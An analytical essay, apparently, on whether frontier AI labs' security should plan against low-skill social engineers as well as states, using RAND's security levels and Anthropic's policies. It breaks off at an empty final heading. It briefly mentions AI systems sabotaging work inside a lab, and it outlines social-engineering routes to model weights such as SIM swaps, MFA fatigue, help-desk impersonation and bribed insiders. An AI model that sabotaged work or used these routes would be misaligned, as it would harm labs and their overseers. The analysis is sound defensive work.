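# Should AI lab security plan against low-skill social engineers as well as nation states?

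## The two kinds of attacker and what a lab has to protect

The companies that train the most capable AI models have to protect the models, the unpublished methods behind them and their customers' data from theft. Public discussion of who might steal these focuses on governments, above all China's. But in the early 2020s, small criminal groups, some with teenage members, broke into many large companies by deceiving or paying employees. Security specialists call this deception social engineering, which means getting access by tricking or pressuring people instead of breaking software. People disagree about whether AI developers give too little weight to these less skilled attackers while preparing for intelligence services.

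Reports on AI lab security in early December 2026 focused on state attackers. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) retold a Financial Times report that security reviews put both companies at or just below the third of five levels on a scale from the research institute RAND. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders, and levels 4 and 5 are meant to stop states. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, told the newspaper that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and drew a conclusion about China. Anthropic disputed the assessments, saying that RAND made them without access to its internal systems. Faisal took the finding to mean that the labs can keep criminals out. That follows only if they have reached level 3, the level meant to stop criminals, and *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps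 Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) put both companies below it.

Weak attackers do come up in the debate, but often only as evidence that stronger ones could get in. The security startup Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July 2026, harmlessly, and reported the flaws it had used. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, infers from such cases that a state could easily steal the labs' secrets. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel with members from government and industry, reasoned in much the same way in its *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023). It studied Lapsus$, a loose criminal group that included several juveniles, and asked how companies that such people could breach would fare against states. One of its members, Joyce (2023), wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board's examination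 of the Lapsus$ attacks* that the attackers had beaten some of the world's best-defended companies with "surprisingly low-cost and well-known techniques". How much a weak attacker's break-in matters in itself depends on what the attacker finds inside.

### What there is to steal

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever copies them can run the model without the developer. RAND (2024) focused on them because they hold nearly everything expensive about a model in one digital object. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that cost, but he still needs the model's architecture, which he may be able to work out from the weights, and computers to run the model. RAND priced running it at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word). The developer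 can no longer restrict or monitor his use, and nobody can recall the copies afterwards. RAND counted at least one leading model, arguably two, that had already leaked irreversibly. The defender's one advantage is that a frontier model's weights run to terabytes, which gives the developer some chance of noticing or blocking the transfer.

A restricted model is one that a developer offers only to its own staff or selected partners. A thief who steals a partner's login can use the model without having its weights, and stealing a login is probably much easier than stealing weights. The developer can close the account but cannot undo what the thief has already done. The model's security therefore depends partly on how well partners protect their logins. OpenAI lets organisations with trusted access attest that they use phishing-resistant authentication, which relies on a login proof, such as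 a hardware key, that works only on the genuine site. There is already a market for stolen or resold AI logins. 张's *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库！AI正在降低黑客门槛*, which retells a Wall Street Journal story, cites data from the security company ThreatDown, according to which criminals can buy access to AI accounts similar to Hacktron's for as little as $800. Hacktron had a version of Anthropic's Claude reserved for qualified security professionals, but it is unclear whether the accounts on sale include ones with this kind of restricted access.

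Algorithmic insights, the unpublished techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train, are harder to protect than weights. They are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some are simple enough to learn from an overheard phone call. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's work on weights to cover them. It cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, while a stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgements of their answers. Someone who stole it before publication would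 have had no model to run, but would have gained an advantage that grew with each new model they trained. The developer cannot take back a stolen insight either, although its value fades once others discover the same thing, which may take weeks or years.

The damage from a stolen training recipe depends on who ends up with it, and that may not be the thief. The argument for putting states first is strong here, because a recipe is worth little without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, and teenagers do not have them. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a teenager who steals a recipe can sell it to someone who does. He can also give it away. Lapsus$ took about 37 gigabytes of source code, from more than 250 projects, from one technology company and put it online for anyone to download. If an AI developer's training code were released the same way, every interested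 government could have it without running an operation.

Customer data is a more familiar target. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that attackers used stolen data for extortion, harassment and further attacks, or sold it on criminal forums. At an AI company, this data includes whatever people have typed to a chatbot. A leak of those conversations is harder to remedy than a leak of passwords, because customers can't change what they already typed.

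Staff accounts matter because of the systems they give access to. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) recounts how Hacktron's researchers took less than 72 hours to take over an OpenAI employee's account that was connected, through the coding agent Codex, to the company's internal code repository. They used flaws in forum software and in OpenAI's login system and deceived nobody, but an attacker who tricked the employee into giving up the same access would presumably have reached the same repository. It was a monorepo, a single store for the code of many projects. GitHub, which hosted it, lets a company control who may change or merge code, but not who may read individual folders within a repository. According to 张, this repository held OpenAI's algorithmic secrets but no weights.

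Plumb reports that the researchers stopped short of reading source code, but 张 says they read some files and stopped when they realised the data might be sensitive. OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the researchers' first report. A fix that fast limits further loss, but it would not have recovered anything an attacker had already copied.

Supplier portals are the tools through which outside firms do support, analytics or other work for a developer. They let an attacker start at an outside firm, where security can be weaker. The Cyber Safety Review Board describes a January 2022 case in which attackers took over the computer of a support contractor at an outsourcing firm and used it to get into the internal tools of the service provider that had hired the firm. Their real targets were the provider's customers. A customer in that position can cut the connection only after it learns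 of a breach two firms away. The Board also found that companies did not always include outsourcing firms in their risk planning.

### How deception gets an outsider in

Many company logins require multi-factor authentication (MFA), meaning a second proof besides the password, such as a texted code, a tap on a phone or a hardware key. Companies use MFA because passwords leak, and the groups that the Board studied could often buy working ones from other criminals. They then needed a way to get past the second proof or avoid the login altogether.

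SIM swapping exploits the phone company, so it can work even if the employer's own staff make no mistakes. The attacker collects basic details about an employee, then gets the employee's number moved to a SIM card he controls, for instance through a phone-company worker's hijacked account. He then receives the employee's calls and texts, including any login code or password-reset message he requests from the employer's system.

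In an MFA fatigue attack, the attacker tries to wear down an employee's patience. The attacker already has the password and tries to log in repeatedly, and each attempt sends a prompt to the employee's phone, sometimes late at night. The attacker gets in if the employee approves just one. In a few cases, the attacker also posed as the help desk in a chat message and encouraged the employee to approve.

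Attackers can target the help desk itself. An attacker calls posing as an employee who cannot log in, having already learned names, departments, and even answers to security questions. If the agent believes him and resets the account, he gets the new credentials. This is hard to defend against because part of the agent's job is to help people who have lost their usual proof of identity.

The attacker emails or texts an employee a link to a fake login page that copies the company's own, and the employee types in a username and password. Some of these pages also capture the session token, the data a site uses to recognise someone who has already logged in. The attacker can then take over the session without giving a second proof of identity.

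Attackers can also pay insiders instead of deceiving them. Lapsus$ advertised for employees and contractors who would hand over their credentials, approve a login prompt or use their own access on the group's behalf. It offered as much as $20,000 a week for SIM swaps at several phone companies. Stronger logins do little to stop this, since the person logging in is who he claims to be.

Researchers saw none of these groups use a previously unknown software flaw, though some exploited known flaws that their victims had not patched. Once inside, the attackers often gained more access by finding credentials that staff had left exposed, such as administrators' passwords in a spreadsheet or access keys in chat messages.

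### Skill, resources and method

People who call an attacker unsophisticated may mean that he has little technical skill, that he has little money and few helpers, or that his methods are cheap. Attackers often fit some of these descriptions but not all.

Hacktron had plenty of skill and few resources. According to 张, its technology chief described the team as three ordinary people with subscriptions to AI tools, but they were professional security researchers who chained together serious flaws that nobody had yet fixed. Lapsus$ is harder to classify because its methods were mostly cheap, yet researchers told the Cyber Safety Review Board that the groups the Board studied often mixed simple tools with advanced technical knowledge. "Low-skill attacker" is therefore best kept for someone who uses cheap, widely known methods and has no new exploits, whatever damage results, a description that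 mostly fits Lapsus$ but not Hacktron.

Rich attackers use cheap methods too. According to a joint advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI published in September 2026, Chinese firms including DeepSeek and Alibaba trained their models on answers collected in bulk from American models. They bought premium subscriptions, shared them among teams of developers and used proxies to get around geographic restrictions. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew. The firms had money and expertise but still chose a cheap method, although they are not a state and this was not a break-in. Extra account protections stopped Lapsus$ when it tried to use SIM swapping to take over the phone accounts of FBI and Defense Department staff. The Board found no link to any state, but judged that a state could easily adapt the technique.

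RAND ranks attackers by a combination of expertise and resources, from one person with a few days and $1,000 to a thousand specialists with years and $1 billion, but the ranking doesn't specify their methods. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated social engineering as feasible at every level. Method matters first to a defender, because a control blocks a method regardless of who uses it. A help desk that refuses to reset an account based on a phone call stops both a teenager and an intelligence officer, although the officer has other methods to try and the teenager may not. None of this shows whether developers who prepare for sophisticated attacks have also blocked the simple ones.

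Several kinds of evidence bear on that, but none is complete. Expert judgement, such as RAND's 32 interviews on weights and its later work with 20 participants on insights, shows what informed people think is feasible, but not how often it happens. Written policies show what developers have promised. Breach reports show how real attackers got in, but they mostly cover companies willing to talk, and some of Lapsus$'s victims declined to help the Board. Incidents at AI developers are the most relevant evidence, but few are public. Research on offenders over-represents those who were caught. Tests of login controls can measure how much protection they give, but an attacker who meets a good control may switch to a method that the test left out.

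## How experts rank attackers, and whether defences against states also stop amateurs

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines the five security levels on which security reviews graded OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. It draws on interviews with experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The report sorts attackers by their resources into five classes, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), and each security level (SL1 to SL5) should stop attackers in the class with the same number. Whether a lab that can stop a state can also stop amateurs depends on what the levels require and on how much of the company the lab applies them to.

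### The five classes of attacker

| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist, or a better hacker trying targets at random | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hacker looking for an opportunity | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicate, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
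| OC4 | Intelligence agency on a standard operation | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | Leading state on a top-priority operation | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of what is public | Years | Up to $1 billion |

Each budget covers one operation. The classes describe operations rather than people, so a capable criminal group counts as OC2 when it sends out untargeted attacks. States also have advantages that money alone does not buy, such as legal cover and the power to intercept communications.

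Lapsus$, the criminal group with teenage members, fits the OC scale badly. It offered $20,000 a week for SIM swaps, twice the total budget of an OC2 operation, which would put it in OC3. But an OC3 operation has ten experienced professionals, and Lapsus$ relied mostly on cheap, well-known methods. A lab that planned for OC1 because the members were teenagers would be preparing for an attacker with much less money than Lapsus$ had.

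RAND also puts insiders in OC3, although they match few of the category's figures. A disgruntled researcher may have no budget and little hacking skill, but already has access that an outsider could spend months trying to get. RAND grouped insiders with criminal syndicates because a developer has to invest about as much to defend against either, even though the measures only partly overlap. SL3 therefore combines both sets of measures. SL2 leaves insiders out, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

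This grouping matters for social engineering because measures against insiders also work against outsiders who pose as them. An attacker who talks a help desk into resetting an employee's account gains that employee's access. This may cost him less than $1,000, but the defences designed for someone with such access start at SL3.

### How likely each method is to work

The experts considered 38 ways of getting closer to a model's weights, known as attack vectors, and scored each from 1 to 5 for every class of attacker. A score of 1 means that a single operation has up to a 20 per cent chance of success. Each further point adds 20 percentage points, so that 5 means more than 80 per cent. The imagined victim is an average technology company with only the common protections of SL1. Success means making useful progress towards the weights, even if several more steps remain, and each score is for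 the most capable attacker in the class. RAND's scores for some of the methods are:

| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Using exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Attacking software that lacks available updates | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Exploiting misconfigured systems | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Using a weaker, alternative way to log in | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
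| Bribery and other cooperation by staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Finding and using single unknown software flaws | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Having a large supply of unknown flaws | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a trained agent in a job | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

An amateur with $1,000 and a few days therefore has roughly an even chance of some success with social engineering. Only exposed credentials and outdated software offer equally good odds, and amateurs score 1 on 28 of the 38 methods. States score just two points higher than amateurs on social engineering, compared with four points higher on finding unknown flaws, and criminal syndicates already have the top score for social engineering. Prices make the amateur's score plausible. RAND cites a phishing service that could get past MFA and reportedly cost $400 a month, well within the amateur's $1,000 budget.

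The scores are informed guesses. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, concentrating on scores they thought were wrong, and the published figures are rough summaries of their views, not averages. They agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about states, so the scores for amateurs are probably more reliable. But the experts were scoring attacks on an ordinary company, and a frontier lab should have better defences. The scores also date from 2024. RAND marked social engineering as a method that could change very rapidly, and its researchers noted that language models were already automating targeted phishing, so a 3 for amateurs may now be too low.

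A security team that checks only RAND's score for alternative logins could wrongly conclude that amateurs are no threat to account recovery. Amateurs score 1 in that category, which includes the procedure for someone who has lost a password or security key, and RAND notes that finding a weak procedure takes a systematic search. But an attacker who phones the help desk doesn't need to search, because anyone can call it. The call also counts as social engineering, where amateurs score 3.

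Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2025 for algorithmic insights, with 20 experts, half of whom attended a workshop in San Francisco. The researchers kept 38 attack vectors from the earlier work and added six, most of which involve watching, listening or talking to people. They cite a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in which testers tried to get sensitive information just by looking, and succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts.

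Besides social engineering, the experts judged other methods feasible even for OC1, including exploiting exposed credentials and misconfigured systems, using former employees, and tampering with software the company builds on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that these methods succeed mainly because the defender's staff or procedures fail, so the attacker needs little technical skill.

This is weaker evidence than the 2024 table. The experts marked each method as feasible or not, and the researchers converted the pooled answers to a five-point scale. The appendix they cite for the full scores doesn't contain them, so "feasible" for an amateur could mean even odds or a fairly remote chance. The two studies also differ on tampering with software that goes into a company's own code, which scored only 1 for amateurs in 2024. It may have become easier, or the experts may have thought differently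 about insights, which are often on researchers' own machines. The studies agree on social engineering and exposed credentials.

Neither study drew on much expertise in low-skill social engineers. The 2024 interviews included two specialists in insider threats, and the 2025 panel included three in human intelligence, or how spies recruit and manipulate people. Neither study lists anyone who studies young offenders or online fraud.

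### What each level requires

The levels are cumulative, so a lab at SL4 must also have every measure from SL1 to SL3. The table gives examples from both studies of measures that concern staff and their access.

| Level | Measures for weights | Measures for insights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MFA, good passwords, basic training for new staff | Confidentiality agreements that name insights, monitoring of key devices |
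| 2 | Weights on servers only, hardware keys for sensitive actions, reviews of suppliers' security | Sharing only with teams that need to know, exit procedures for leavers |
| 3 | Interfaces that make copying hard, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme | Formal compartments, screening of new staff, alerts on unusual behaviour, no personal devices |
| 4 | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, occasional integrity tests for staff | Two people to open the most sensitive material, copies marked so that leaks are traceable |
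| 5 | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone | Security-cleared staff, no remote work, possibly living quarters on site |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the difference with an invented researcher, Dr. Chen, whose account an attacker takes over. At level 1, any employee can open any team's documents, so one stolen login exposes the whole company's methods. At level 2, the attacker gets her own team's material and whatever colleagues elsewhere have shared with her. At level 3, other teams send her only summaries that leave out the techniques, and unusual requests between teams raise an alert. At level 4, each team's data has its own encryption keys, so even an attacker with full control of her team's servers learns nothing about another team's work.

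The example is invented, but the reasoning applies to any attacker who enters through one person's account. Compartments that a lab builds to guard against foreign spies also limit what a teenager can get by tricking Dr. Chen. They don't stop him from tricking her, and he still gets everything she can open.

Detailed requirements for the top level are newer. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) was drafted with frontier labs, government partners and security experts, and builds on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. Its five areas are personnel, networks, buildings, machines and the supply chain. *Security Architecture*, the part of the standard that covers these areas, says that five sensitivity tiers determine how thoroughly a lab vets its staff. The standard's website still lists personnel vetting among the open questions.

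Vetting is of limited use against social engineers. It may identify someone likely to sell access, but a loyal employee who passes every check can still be deceived. The first version of the standard concentrates on requirements that take years to meet, such as those for buildings and hardware, and states that a lab also needs most of the controls in existing high-security baselines. A lab that met only the new requirements could have a building fit for SL5 while its help desk still reset accounts for impostors with a plausible story.

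### Whether stopping states stops everyone else

RAND defines each class of attacker as having all the capacities of the classes below it, so a state can do anything an amateur can. A system that stops everything a state can do therefore also stops everything an amateur can do. A lab with a help desk that an amateur could fool has not met SL1 to SL3, so it is not at SL4.

The logic holds only for labs that meet the levels in full, and a lab can spend heavily on defence against states without doing so. RAND warns that investment against one category of attack does not make up for gaps in another, because each can be a separate path to the weights. For example, if an extra, badly protected copy of the weights exists, a thief can ignore the protection around the main one. Labs should therefore put mature versions of one level's measures in place before paying for the next level's, and start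 early only on measures that take years.

A lab can also protect different assets at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that a developer might reasonably aim for level 4 on weights and level 2 on insights, if it thinks thieves are more likely to go after the weights. It could then truthfully say that it defends its weights against states, even though a criminal syndicate could probably steal its research. Neither study covers customers' conversations or partners' logins.

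Suppose a lab has strong security only for its model weights. They are on an isolated network, hardware limits how fast data can leave, and two people must approve any access. An attacker phones the firm that handles the lab's customer support, poses as one of the firm's employees and gets a password reset. He cannot reach the weights, but he can read customers' conversations. If the support firm's staff can also see the lab's internal chat, he may find researchers discussing unpublished methods. The lab's expensive protections do not stop this attack, because they cover only the system that holds the weights.

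Some of this gap would close if the lab applied RAND's levels to the whole company. SL2 calls for reviews of suppliers' security, and SL3 calls for supply-chain security that matches the lab's own. The gap is harder to close at the help desk. The overview of the levels mentions hardware keys under access to weights, but its general requirement for staff accounts is MFA, with no type specified. Neither that overview nor the newer list of measures for insights covers how to check the identity of a caller who wants an account reset, so a lab could meet every item in both and still leave that check to the judgement of whoever answers the phone.

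### What repeated attempts do to the odds

RAND's scores are for one operation, and the study notes that the chance of at least one success rises when many attackers try. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If a lab is so well defended that an amateur has a 1 per cent chance, the chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. It takes 69 attempts to reach even odds, and about 160 to match a single state operation with an 80 per cent chance. The 1 per cent figure is only an illustration, but a lab could rank its attackers correctly by skill and still be wrong about who is more likely to get in.

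The result depends heavily on the attempts being independent. Suppose instead that one lab in a hundred has a help desk that resets accounts for any caller, and the other 99 always refuse. The first call to a randomly chosen lab still has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding. But the next 199 calls to that lab would get the same answer as the first, so the chance of success after 200 calls is still 1 per cent.

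Real attempts fall between these cases. Prompts sent to 200 employees are fairly independent, since each employee may be tired or distracted on a different night. Attempts to phish a login that needs a hardware key are less independent, since most fail because the key doesn't work on a fake site. This favours controls that don't rely on each employee's judgement. If training halved each attempt's chance of success to 0.5 per cent, 200 independent attempts would still have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success.

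States can repeat their attempts too. RAND estimates that the most capable countries can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. Like amateurs, these countries have many targets besides AI labs.

A different objection, from the economics of crime, is that most of the 200 attempts would never happen. Many internet users have weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, yet most come to no harm. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argue that this is because someone who attacks people in bulk has to make a profit on average, and many attacks cost more to carry out at scale than they bring in. An attack can therefore work on some victims without being worth anyone's time. If only two people a year try to enter a lab, and each has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding, the yearly risk is about 2 per cent.

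This reasoning applies best to attackers who choose among millions of similar victims. There are only a few frontier labs, and one success at any of them could make up for many failed phone calls. Some attackers also want attention or amusement more than money, and a famous AI company may attract them even if nothing in it is easy to sell. The experts' scores do not settle the matter, because they partly reflect whether an attacker would be willing to go ahead, but only for an attacker who already wants the weights. The argument depends on how many amateurs try to get into AI labs, which neither study estimates.

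### How the thief's motive changes the harm

Even frequent break-ins by amateurs might deserve a low priority if they did little damage. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deliberately do not estimate the harm from particular thefts, so comparing attackers by motive has to rely mostly on reasoning about who ends up with the stolen material and what they can do with it.

A state can make the most of what it steals if nobody knows about the theft, so it has good reason to keep quiet. RAND reports that most intrusions by the most capable groups go undiscovered for years. A country one year behind could get about three times as much from its existing chips by stealing the missing year of algorithmic progress, since the progress that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite amounts to roughly a threefold gain in effective computing power each year. That would matter most to a country that cannot buy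 all the chips it wants.

A public leak gives the same material to that state and to everyone else, so criminals or terrorists could get a dangerous model they could never have stolen themselves. If the model made it easier to build weapons, this might be worse than theft by a state that already has such weapons. A leaked training recipe would be of little use to criminals or terrorists. The developer at least learns of a public leak and can warn people, and the state gets no exclusive advantage.

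An extortionist has a reason to keep stolen material private while he negotiates, since publishing it would end his leverage. But the victim cannot verify that he deleted his copy after being paid, and if the victim refuses to pay, he may leak the material or sell it to a better-equipped buyer. A curious intruder who looks around and leaves probably does the least harm. But if he keeps a copy of a model on his home computer, that copy is only as secure as the computer, even if the lab had guarded the model against states.

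An amateur's theft of a model becomes as serious as a state's if a state gets the copy, whatever the amateur's motive. But many copies stolen by amateurs will never reach a state, while a state that steals a model already has the means to use it.

### The case for putting states first

Besides this difference in harm, there are other reasons to give states priority without dismissing amateurs. One is that the public record may undercount state attacks. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by highly resourced states had never become public. If so, the missing cases are mostly the work of the strongest attackers, and counting known breaches overstates amateurs' share of the problem.

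States also have capabilities that ordinary good practice doesn't prepare a lab for. An attacker with two unknown software flaws may run into a second layer of defence or a monitoring system, which an attacker with fifty can also defeat. Chinese law requires researchers who disclose such flaws to tell the state before the company responsible, and RAND cites reports that the state uses them in attacks. A state that has built up its tools over years can use them against one more target at little extra cost, so a lab that estimates the cost of a break-in from scratch will underestimate the threat.

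The strongest reason to start on defences against states now is that they can take so long to build. A lab can change its rules for resetting accounts fairly quickly, but an isolated facility or a supply of security-cleared staff can take years. Some of the work also depends on other companies. *Security Architecture* warns that security features in AI chips take years to develop and that a lab cannot influence a chipmaker's plans once they are made. A lab that dealt with amateurs first and states afterwards might have models that states badly want long before it had anywhere safe to keep them.

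This is a good argument for starting early on defences against states, but not for putting off the basic ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that levels 1 and 2 impose little burden and match what good companies already do. Postponing them would free very little money for secure buildings. The harder trade-offs begin at level 3, where the measures start to slow researchers down. Level 3 also provides most of a lab's protection against someone using a real employee's account, whether that person is a spy, a bribed contractor or a teenager who tricked the help desk over the phone.

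The experts disagree most about the levels above SL3. Some told RAND that SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others said that no system could seriously hinder a top state's highest-priority operation. If SL3 is enough, a lab that carries it out thoroughly needs nothing more. If nothing can hold off a determined top state, SL5 would achieve little, although SL4 might still stop more routine operations. A lab that wants SL4 or SL5 must also complete SL3, so neither view is a reason to leave the lower levels unfinished.

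## What developers' security policies and the law ask for

Anthropic's published security standard commits the company to protecting against criminals, but not against states that specifically target it. If developers gave low-skill attackers too little weight, their policies would presumably concentrate on states instead.

### Whom Anthropic plans to stop

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary plan for keeping catastrophic risks from its models low. The company protects its more capable models with measures it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), on a scale separate from RAND's. It first applied them when it released Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

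Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect that May, lists the attackers that security measures should keep from stealing a model's weights. They include hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, Anthropic's own employees, and state programmes that use broad techniques not aimed at Anthropic. The standard leaves out state operations that target the company specifically. It also leaves out about ten other groups with state-like resources that can build new attacks from unknown software flaws.

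Lapsus$ would count as a criminal hacker group however young its members were, so Anthropic's standard covers it. The claim that developers underweight such groups is therefore wrong about Anthropic if it means that the company doesn't name them as attackers.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, keeps roughly the same division and describes ten controls. Several would help against someone with a stolen password. Staff use hardware keys, and only approved devices that Anthropic manages can log in to systems containing weights. An attacker with valid credentials still can't carry out sensitive operations from outside approved network locations. A caller who persuaded the help desk to register a new key in an employee's name would still need an approved device, an approved connection and a second employee's agreement to reach the weights. Getting all three would be hard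 for an attacker with no exploits. But this is Anthropic's own account of its defences, and the company redacted a note on the rule about second approvals.

### The insiders left out of the standard

The May 2025 revision also narrowed the set of insiders the standard covers. The earlier version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The word "sophisticated" is misleading because Anthropic defines it by access rather than skill. A sophisticated insider has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or can request temporary access. An engineer who knows nothing about hacking therefore counts as sophisticated if she can request temporary access to a server that holds weights. The standard does cover basic insiders, who have no such access and cannot request it.

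If a group like Lapsus$ bribed that engineer, the standard would cover the group but not her, and it is unclear from the text whether the attack would be covered. If the group instead tricked her and used her account, the standard would presumably cover the attack, although the logins in the two cases might look identical in the records.

Anthropic's own controls don't shrink the excluded group much. In October 2024 the company said it planned to replace standing access to weights with temporary access, granted only after a hardware-key prompt, a written justification and a colleague's approval. The plans are still on Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026). This is good practice, but everyone who may request access is still a sophisticated insider under the definition.

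The company gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. The weapons risk it had in mind would arise if many people could use a model without its safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that reliably defeats those safeguards, was more likely than theft to cause this. It also thought employees added little to the risk because few of them could steal a model. Its main worry about automated AI research was AI systems sabotaging work inside the company, which doesn't require anyone to steal weights.

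That reasoning works fairly well for an employee who steals a model for her own use, but less well once outsiders are involved. Even if few employees have access, far more people could try to bribe one of them, and a single theft followed by a public leak could give many people a model without safeguards. Anthropic could answer that most people don't have computers able to run a frontier model, whereas anyone can paste a jailbreak into a chat window. That answer fails if someone hosts the stolen model for others.

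### Whether a cloud company's staff are insiders

Anthropic runs its models in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so some people who can get near the weights work for other companies. In late 2025 this led to a public argument about what "insider" means.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promised protection against corporate espionage teams and made no exception for the three cloud companies that host Claude. He wrote that if a senior executive at one of them ordered a theft, the company's own team could get physical access to a machine holding the weights and copy them without too much difficulty. He thought it about 50 per cent likely that one of the three had a team capable of this, and about 6 per cent likely that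 any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. These figures are his own guesses, and he inferred where the weights were from the regions in which the cloud companies offer Claude.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the exclusion of sophisticated insiders dealt with the concern. Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, also considered the scenario out of scope. He understood "insider" to mean anyone with authorised access, whoever employs them, citing a definition from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. He also doubted that the cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners.

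Habryka objected that nobody he had asked outside Anthropic read the word that way. He understood the definition to cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky did not think that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to weights. He considered the standard to cover partners' employees who could physically reach the machines but had no authorised access to the weights. The written definition is looser than his because it refers to access to the systems that process weights. Karnofsky said he would push for a clearer text, but the February 2026 Risk Report defines sophisticated insiders in almost the same words and does not specify whose employees it means.

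Habryka's scenario involves one of the world's richest companies, but the definition also matters in much more ordinary cases, such as a criminal paying a data-centre technician to copy something from a machine. On Karnofsky's reading, Anthropic has promised to defend against that technician, though it may not have on the literal reading. The machine's defences are the same either way, so the dispute is about what outsiders can hold Anthropic to.

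Karnofsky also explained the standard's purpose. Given what models could do at the time, he was mainly concerned about individuals and small groups of terrorists, and he thought keeping out most opportunistic attackers was enough to contain that threat. So at least one person involved in the policy deliberately prioritized weaker attackers.

### Anthropic's plans for stronger models

Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections, or stronger ones, for models that could help someone with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons. It recommends that the industry take precautions against "opportunistic theft of model weights", such as central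 control over third-party applications and software updates, and it expects to meet this recommendation itself.

The recommendations become stricter as models improve. Once a model could replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons, or automate AI research, Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with RAND's level 4. Once AI research is automated, a developer should also be able to argue that even malicious insiders with the greatest possible access would gain little ability to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require controls on everyone, including the chief executive. The people whom ASL-3 leaves out would then be among a developer's main concerns. Anthropic does not commit to meeting these stricter recommendations on its own. It does plan, by itself, to research unusually strong security and to keep central records of all critical AI development, which AI systems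 would search for signs of trouble, including suspicious behaviour by staff.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), last updated on 19 October, sets out the company's detailed targets. Its main security goal is to achieve "a strong majority" of a list of improvements across many areas by 1 July 2027. The company reasons that security depends on "the strength of the weakest link", which is close to what critics of state-centred planning ask for. The list is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it includes the help desk.

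In May 2026 Anthropic postponed the first phase of its research into extreme security from 15 May to 30 September so that the same people could speed up general security improvements, which it expected to bring more safety benefit. It also doubted that isolated networks, which have no connection to the outside, would be feasible within one or two years. The company put ordinary hardening ahead of a defence meant for the strongest attackers, which is some of the best public evidence against the charge of underweighting basic security.

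By October, the isolation work looked more promising. Anthropic had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security and was testing how much the security reduced productivity. It had not focused on the physical protection such a system would need, but it planned to put some systems for running models into isolated environments soon. It also added goals for the physical security of data centres.

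The timing is less reassuring, because Anthropic considers it plausible that AI could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, several months before the deadline for fixing its weak links. The roadmap does not include the general improvements among the work the company expects to have finished by early 2027.

### The other developers

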